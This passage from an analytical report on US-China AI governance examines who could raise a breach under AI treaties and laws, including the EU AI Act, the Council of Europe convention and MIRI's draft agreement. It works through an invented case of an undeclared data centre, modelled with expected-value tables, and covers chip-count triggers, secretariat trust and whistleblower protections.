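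Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 11 November that the dialogue had begun and the two sides were setting up the channel. A day later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as a proposal.

Accounts of the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on guardrails. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports only that Xi Jinping called for closer coordination on safety and for keeping AI under human control. Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made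 with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement contains that promise.

A government cannot easily complain about a breach of an unwritten promise, because the other side can dispute what it promised. The channel is also narrower than a compliance procedure. Governments would use it to warn each other about serious incidents, but it gives neither a right to an answer about a suspected breach.

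The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights is the first binding treaty on AI. The United States signed it in September 2024, and China has not signed. Parties must report to a conference of all the parties on how they have carried it out, within two years of joining and periodically after that. Parties that disagree about how one of them applies the convention must negotiate or use other peaceful means, which can include going to the conference. The convention has no committee that hears cases, although people harmed by an AI system should be able to complain to the authorities at home. It also leaves out national defence and does not oblige parties to apply it to activities that protect national security, so it probably would not cover a secret military data centre.

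The European Union's AI Act has clearer rules on who can prompt a case, but they concern companies. Article 89 lets a "downstream provider", a firm that builds its product on another firm's model, complain to the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission. The complaint must set out the facts, the rule at issue and why the firm thinks the model's maker broke it. Under Article 90, a panel of independent experts can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or is powerful enough to fall under stricter duties. The Commission can then demand documents or test the model, but it does not have to.

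National authorities within the EU can ask the Commission to use these powers, but foreign governments have no such right. The Act gives its routes to customers with an interest of their own, much as Basel requires direct involvement, and to experts, much as Kyoto relied on review teams. Its triggers also lead to an office that can act on its findings, which is unusual. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eleven of the twenty had a body that evaluates AI, but only the European office had this power.

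### Who may raise a breach in the draft treaties

Several groups have drafted treaties that governments might adopt if they became alarmed enough. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on AI systems that take more than a set amount of computation to train. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a longer draft from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Under this draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits training runs and monitors computer chips.

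| Route | Miotti's draft | The draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Self-referral | Parties declare where their large concentrations of advanced hardware are | A party that discovers a training run over the limits must report and halt it |
| Party complaint | Parties must report "suspected noncompliance", but to no named body | "Any Party" may raise a concern; an explanation is due within five days |
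| Secretariat or committee | None; an agency is left to later talks | Staff analysis can lead the council to propose an inspection |
| Automatic trigger | None | None in the articles on disputes and inspections, though registers of chip clusters fall due every 90 days |
| Public and whistleblowers | Protection for people who report to a state or a trusted agency | Confidential channels to the staff, protection and asylum |

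The draft by Scher and colleagues lets any party file a complaint, but its council must agree by consensus before inspectors can visit a suspected site. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, neither the accusing state nor the accused state votes on whether an inspection goes ahead.

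*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let a majority of a 15-member council approve an inspection. The council would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A majority rule gives a complaint against a great power a better chance, but it also gives that power a reason to stay out of the treaty. This is presumably why Scher and colleagues, who stress that both countries must take part, chose consensus.

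A second difficulty is that inspectors could arrive after a banned training run has finished. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans any run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. By its figures, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent could reach that limit in about 28 hours. An accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern, five days to explain, and another 24 hours to let inspectors in once the council agrees. Even if the council agreed at once, the periods for explaining and admitting inspectors could take six days, long enough for any site with more than about 2,000 chips to exceed the limit.

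The draft's defenders can argue that a single run at the limit is not a catastrophe, and that a serious secret project would need months of runs and experiments. The five-day deadline is already half as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention's, and Scher and colleagues suggest it may need to be even shorter.

In an emergency, the draft lets a party act alone on "credible evidence" of a dangerous project. The party may take protective measures ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes, and the council reviews them afterwards. A state that expected a veto might go straight to these measures. The right to complain would then be useful mainly for building a record before acting.

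MIRI was still proposing the draft in May 2026, when its *Summary* (2026) went through the fifteen articles. In the conference version published that July, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) conceded that governments did not yet have the political will to adopt it. The draft is therefore good evidence of what specialists think a treaty would need, but not of what the United States or China would sign.

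### An invented case: the undeclared data centre

Suppose two rival states, Northland and Southland, have joined a treaty that requires each to declare every cluster of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. The states and the numbers attached to their choices are invented. Southland files its declaration on time. A month later, Northland's satellites detect a large building with a new substation and unusually strong heat, and Northland's analysts conclude that it holds about 20,000 undeclared chips.

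Southland's site is a realistic size. Scher and colleagues think satellites can usually reveal clusters above 10,000 chips, and the chips alone at the site would draw about 14 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) uses the same 10,000-chip figure, but notes that it comes from a single open-source analysis and that intelligence agencies may see more. The paper leaves open what should happen after detection, which is the question Northland faces.

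Northland can apply the filing rule to each route, in the form

margin = p × G − (R + S + E)

As before, p is the chance that the route works, which here means getting Southland to open the site. The gain, G, is set at 100, and R, S and E are the losses from retaliation, exposed sources and effort. A route is worth using if its margin is above zero, and Northland should choose the one with the largest margin.

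| What Northland does | p | p × G | R | S | E | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the site in private talks | 0.12 | 12 | 1 | 5 | 1 | +5 |
| Files a party complaint, with its photographs | 0.35 | 35 | 15 | 25 | 3 | −8 |
| Gives the evidence in confidence to the secretariat | 0.20 | 20 | 4 | 5 | 2 | +9 |
| Points researchers to the site, so that the committee can open a case on their report | 0.08 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 1 | +2 |
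| Encourages insiders to come forward | 0.06 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Waits for the automatic trigger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A party complaint is the most likely to succeed because it sets a deadline and shows the evidence to every other party. But it would also show Southland how sharp Northland's photographs are. The secretariat can use the same evidence without publishing it, so a tip to the staff would reveal much less and is the better choice overall. The automatic trigger has no effect here because Southland filed on time.

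Self-referral is Southland's choice, so it needs a different calculation. Southland has reason to report itself only if its gain from keeping the site secret is less than the chance of discovery multiplied by the loss from the response it would avoid by coming forward. If the site is worth 60 to Southland, the chance of discovery is 0.3 and the avoidable loss is 40, coming forward reduces its expected loss by only 12, so it stays quiet.

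The next table changes one of Northland's assumptions at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| The change | Northland's best choice | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial photographs already show the site, so S is zero on every route | Party complaint | +17 |
| Other governments think the secretariat favours Northland, so the tip's chance falls from 0.20 to 0.10 | Private talks | +5 |
| The secretariat must pass everything it receives to Southland, so the tip's S rises from 5 to 25 | Private talks | +5 |
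| The gain, G, rises from 100 to 300 | Party complaint | +62 |
| The gain falls from 100 to 20 | Silence | 0 |
| Analysts are only half sure what the building is, so every chance halves | Silence | 0 |
| Southland would not retaliate against a complaint, so its R falls from 15 to 0 | Tip to the secretariat | +9 |

Exposure of sources and the size of the stake matter most in this example. With no risk of retaliation, the party complaint is worth filing, at +7, but the confidential tip is still slightly better. The complaint becomes the better choice once the gain exceeds about 213.

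Doubt about what the building is also has a large effect. Scher and colleagues point out that aluminium smelters and desalination plants draw amounts of power comparable to AI data centres, and they suggest that inspectors visit smelters to check that nobody has converted them. Northland would lose credibility if it accused Southland of hiding a data centre that turned out to be a smelter, so it might well watch for longer before using any route.

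Different invented numbers would give different answers, and real governments do not decide by a single calculation. Northland might accept a loss on this case to show that it will pursue the next one, and the rule leaves out that motive. The calculation is still useful for identifying which treaty clauses can change a government's choice.

### Party complaints between rivals

Rival states in AI would have a better reason to complain than members of the ozone treaty did. No government had much to gain by complaining about CFC-11, because each bore only a small share of the harm. If one of two leading AI powers secretly broke a limit on training, the other would bear much of the danger. Its position would be roughly that of a government whose steel exporters are shut out of a market, and those governments do complain. This is an inference from trade, since no AI limit has yet produced a complaint.

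A formal finding can also help a state that already knows about a violation. Its allies may want one before they join sanctions, and the council in the draft by Scher and colleagues can call for sanctions once it has established a violation.

The risks are also larger than they were for Montenegro or Romania. Proof of a hidden data centre would probably come from satellites, intercepted messages or informers. The United States and China could also retaliate outside the treaty, through their many other disputes. On 16 November 2026, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Global Times reports that two Chinese ministries objected. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the two countries' improved relations. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January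 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A complaint filed that winter could easily have hurt the complainant in the tariff talks.

The accused state could also respond with its own complaint. Both countries have many large data centres and many officials who could make mistakes in declaring them, so a search for errors would probably find some. Scher and colleagues cap challenge inspections at 20 a year on any one party's territory, which would limit such harassment.

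A third country could file instead of a rival, since the draft treaty lets any party raise a concern. It might rely on commercial photographs, so the case would not involve the rivals' sources. But a smaller country would have to consider its own trade with the accused, and South Africa's failed complaint under the Kyoto Protocol is a discouraging precedent.

This suggests that rivals would want a right to complain but would rarely use it. They would be most likely to file when the evidence was already public, when relations had broken down, or when the stakes were so high that they no longer cared about exposing a source. The consensus rule would make even these complaints rare. If Southland could veto an inspection and that cut the complaint's chance of success from 0.35 to 0.05, Northland's margin would fall to −38.

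### Self-referral: accidents and deliberate breaches

Governments tend to accept self-reporting before anything stronger, as many did in the Paris negotiations. The first arrangement the United States and China agreed on is also a channel that each would use mainly to report its own incidents to the other.

A rival state has good reason to report its own accidents. If one of its AI systems got out of control and attacked computers abroad, the other government might think the attack was deliberate. An early warning could prevent that, and Bessent named preventing misunderstandings as one of the dialogue's aims. The state giving the warning would benefit even if no treaty offered it aid, which makes self-referral more attractive here than it was under the Basel Convention.

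A government must know about such an incident before it can refer itself, and it will often have to learn of it from the company whose system caused it. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that American and Chinese companies do not currently supply the information the new channel would need. No US federal rule specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a 2026 agreement between the administration and leading companies, commits them to find and fix safety problems but sets no reporting duty or deadline. China's government has wide authority over its technology companies, but it splits oversight of AI among several ministries and agencies and has no central body for AI safety.

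Scher and colleagues make self-referral a duty. A party that discovers an illegal training run must report it and stop it, whoever started it. The word "discovers" weakens the duty, because a government that does not look for illegal runs has nothing to report. The duty would work best where a private firm had broken the rules without its government's knowledge. If the firm's hidden site were worth only 5 to Southland instead of 60, the saving of 12 from coming forward would be enough for Southland to report it.

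More satellites would not be enough to make a state confess to a deliberate project. With the first set of numbers, Southland would keep quiet even if it were certain to be caught, because the site is worth 60 and coming forward saves at most 40. At a 0.3 chance of discovery, the avoidable cost would have to rise above 200 for Southland to come forward. Under a treaty that relied on self-referral, states would therefore report accidents and rogue companies, but very few of the breaches a rival fears most.

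### Automatic triggers and a chip count

Apart from self-referral, an automatic trigger would probably be the easiest route for rivals to accept. Nobody has to accuse anyone, and the rule applies equally to both sides. The Paris rule has opened cases on some of the largest emitters, which is strong evidence that such a trigger can reach powerful states. It is uncertain whether those states would accept one for their data centres, because a climate plan is public, while the location of a computing cluster may be a military secret.

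The draft by Scher and colleagues already sets deadlines that could be used to trigger a case. Each party would submit a register of its clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. If a case opened automatically the day after a missed update, a government could dispute only whether the file had arrived. This rule would also stop a rival from quietly letting its declarations lapse, which would otherwise be an easy way to make the treaty useless.

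The trigger does not catch a false register filed on time, as Southland's was. A rule on missing documents could even make matters slightly worse, because a government that hesitated over what to declare would be safer filing an incomplete register than a late one.

Treaty staff could partly close this gap by checking the register against the trade in chips, much as the Montreal secretariat calculates consumption:

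chips that should be declared = chips made or bought − chips exported or destroyed

Suppose, again with invented figures, that Southland acquired 500,000 large-cluster chips and exported or destroyed 20,000. Its register should then list 480,000. If it lists only 460,000, then 20,000 are missing, and the treaty could require the committee to open a case even without a photograph as evidence. This calculation relies on sales records, which Scher and colleagues expect to be fairly complete because a few companies make and sell most AI chips.

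The method cannot detect chips that never entered those records. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China. If Southland had filled its hidden site with smuggled chips, the count would balance and no case would open. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, staff would track new chips from the factory onwards, so the count would become more reliable as older hardware wore out. It would be least reliable in the first years, when suspicion would be greatest.

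Disputes over definitions could also weaken an automatic trigger. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they stand together, have fast links between machines, or work jointly on a task, and it leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. A government could spread chips over many small rooms and argue that none of the rooms held a cluster. Paris committee members disagreed even about whether one plan had replaced another, so a technical body would need to settle such questions before a trigger on chip clusters could run automatically.

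### Secretariats and the problem of trust

In the invented case, Northland's best route is a confidential tip to the secretariat, though this route is also the first to stop working when trust breaks down. American photographs helped the IAEA establish North Korea's breach, but North Korea called the agency biased and did not comply.

An AI secretariat would depend on the two rivals even more than the IAEA depends on its members. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the council appoints and can recall the Director-General, and its members pay the regular budget. At first, the United States and China would do both, and either could veto a decision by the staff. These arrangements would reassure each state that the other could not control the staff, but they would also make the staff cautious about opening a case against either.

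The draft requires the staff to give the United States and China all the information they receive or generate, without filtering it. It also promises to protect state secrets and to keep the risk to intelligence sources minimal. These promises seem hard to reconcile if Washington hands over evidence about a Chinese site, because the first, read literally, would send that evidence to Beijing. A confidential tip would then lose its main advantage. With S at 25, the tip's margin drops from +9 to −11.

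Intelligence services already have a rule that would fix this. Under originator control, whoever supplies information decides who else may see it. Scher and colleagues cite the rule as a precedent for protecting research secrets, and negotiators could extend it to tips about breaches. But the accused state would then face evidence it could not examine, as Russia complained in the Navalny case. A sensible compromise would let the staff use a tip to decide where to look, but require any finding to rest on what inspectors saw or measured themselves.

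Joint staffing is another answer to mistrust. Scher and colleagues would require inspectors from both countries to approve, in writing and on site, every training run above a lower limit. Each side could then rely on its own people instead of trusting an official to be neutral. This resembles the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, in which each side inspected the other. The 1991 START treaty led to hundreds of such visits in its first few years. Joint inspectors work well at declared sites, but at a suspected site, two inspectors who report to rival governments may disagree.

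Staff from other countries could break such a deadlock, and some countries have suitable experts. The United Kingdom's AI institute has a budget of almost 90 million dollars a year, according to Lee and Hedlin, while its US federal counterpart has 15 million. But China may see British experts as an extension of the American side. Russia accuses the OPCW of serving the West, which suggests that good technical work does not end such suspicions. Rivals would probably be quick to use a secretariat to deal with late declarations and figures that do not add up. They would give it secret evidence only after it had handled less sensitive material for some years without leaking or taking sides.

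If the committee could open a case itself, it could act on a report by independent researchers who had found the site in commercial photographs, and Northland would not have to appear. But the committee would need members willing to offend a great power, and the route would be useless against either rival if the rules required the consent of both.

### The public and whistleblowers

Scher and colleagues rate satellites as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 chips abroad, somewhat useful at 1,000 and of no use at 100. They rate whistleblowers as very useful at every size down to 16 chips. A few dozen people have to install the machines, cool them and write the software, and some of them may think the project is dangerous. If Scher and colleagues are right, insiders are the best source for the breaches that every other route misses.

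Countries differ in how safely their people can speak. This affected complaints under the Aarhus Convention and would probably affect complaints about AI. In an open country, engineers can talk to reporters, companies publish plans for new data centres, and residents object to the power lines. A person who reported a secret project in a closed country might go to prison.

Suppose 200 people know about a hidden site, and each has a chance q of reporting it in any given year. The chance that at least one of them does is

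1 − (1 − q)²⁰⁰

If q is 1 in 1,000 in the open country and 1 in 20,000 in the closed one, the chance of a report each year is about 18 per cent in the open country and about 1 per cent in the closed one. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a clause with the same wording for both sides could leave the open country far more exposed.

Scher and colleagues try to narrow the gap. Their draft would void confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting breaches, treat retaliation as a violation, and have parties offer asylum and safe passage to informants and their families. If that raised the closed country's figure to 1 in 4,000, the yearly chance of a report would be about 5 per cent. The United States has made similar offers before. A 1949 law allows the country to admit up to 100 people a year who have helped American intelligence, and a 1992 law set aside up to 750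 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union.

A closed government would see those precedents differently, and could say that the asylum clause let its rival recruit spies under cover of a treaty. Scher and colleagues concede that paying informants could look like paying people to betray their countries. If its own engineers brought a case, such a government might leave the treaty, as Belarus left the Aarhus Convention.

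The open country would have reasons to object too. Its companies would face many complaints, some from competitors or from groups that oppose AI altogether, while its rival's companies would face almost none. But if no credible reports contradict the open country's register, that is some evidence that the register is accurate, and its rival can't offer similar reassurance. An open country that intended to comply might therefore accept more complaints in order to be believed.

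Neither side seems likely to agree that any member of the public could open a formal case against it. Both are more likely to accept a narrower rule that lets employees give information in confidence to the treaty's staff, who would decide whether it justifies an inquiry. This route would depend on the staff's ability to keep the employee's name secret. If every document had to be sent to both governments, an engineer in Southland who came forward would be taking an extraordinary risk.
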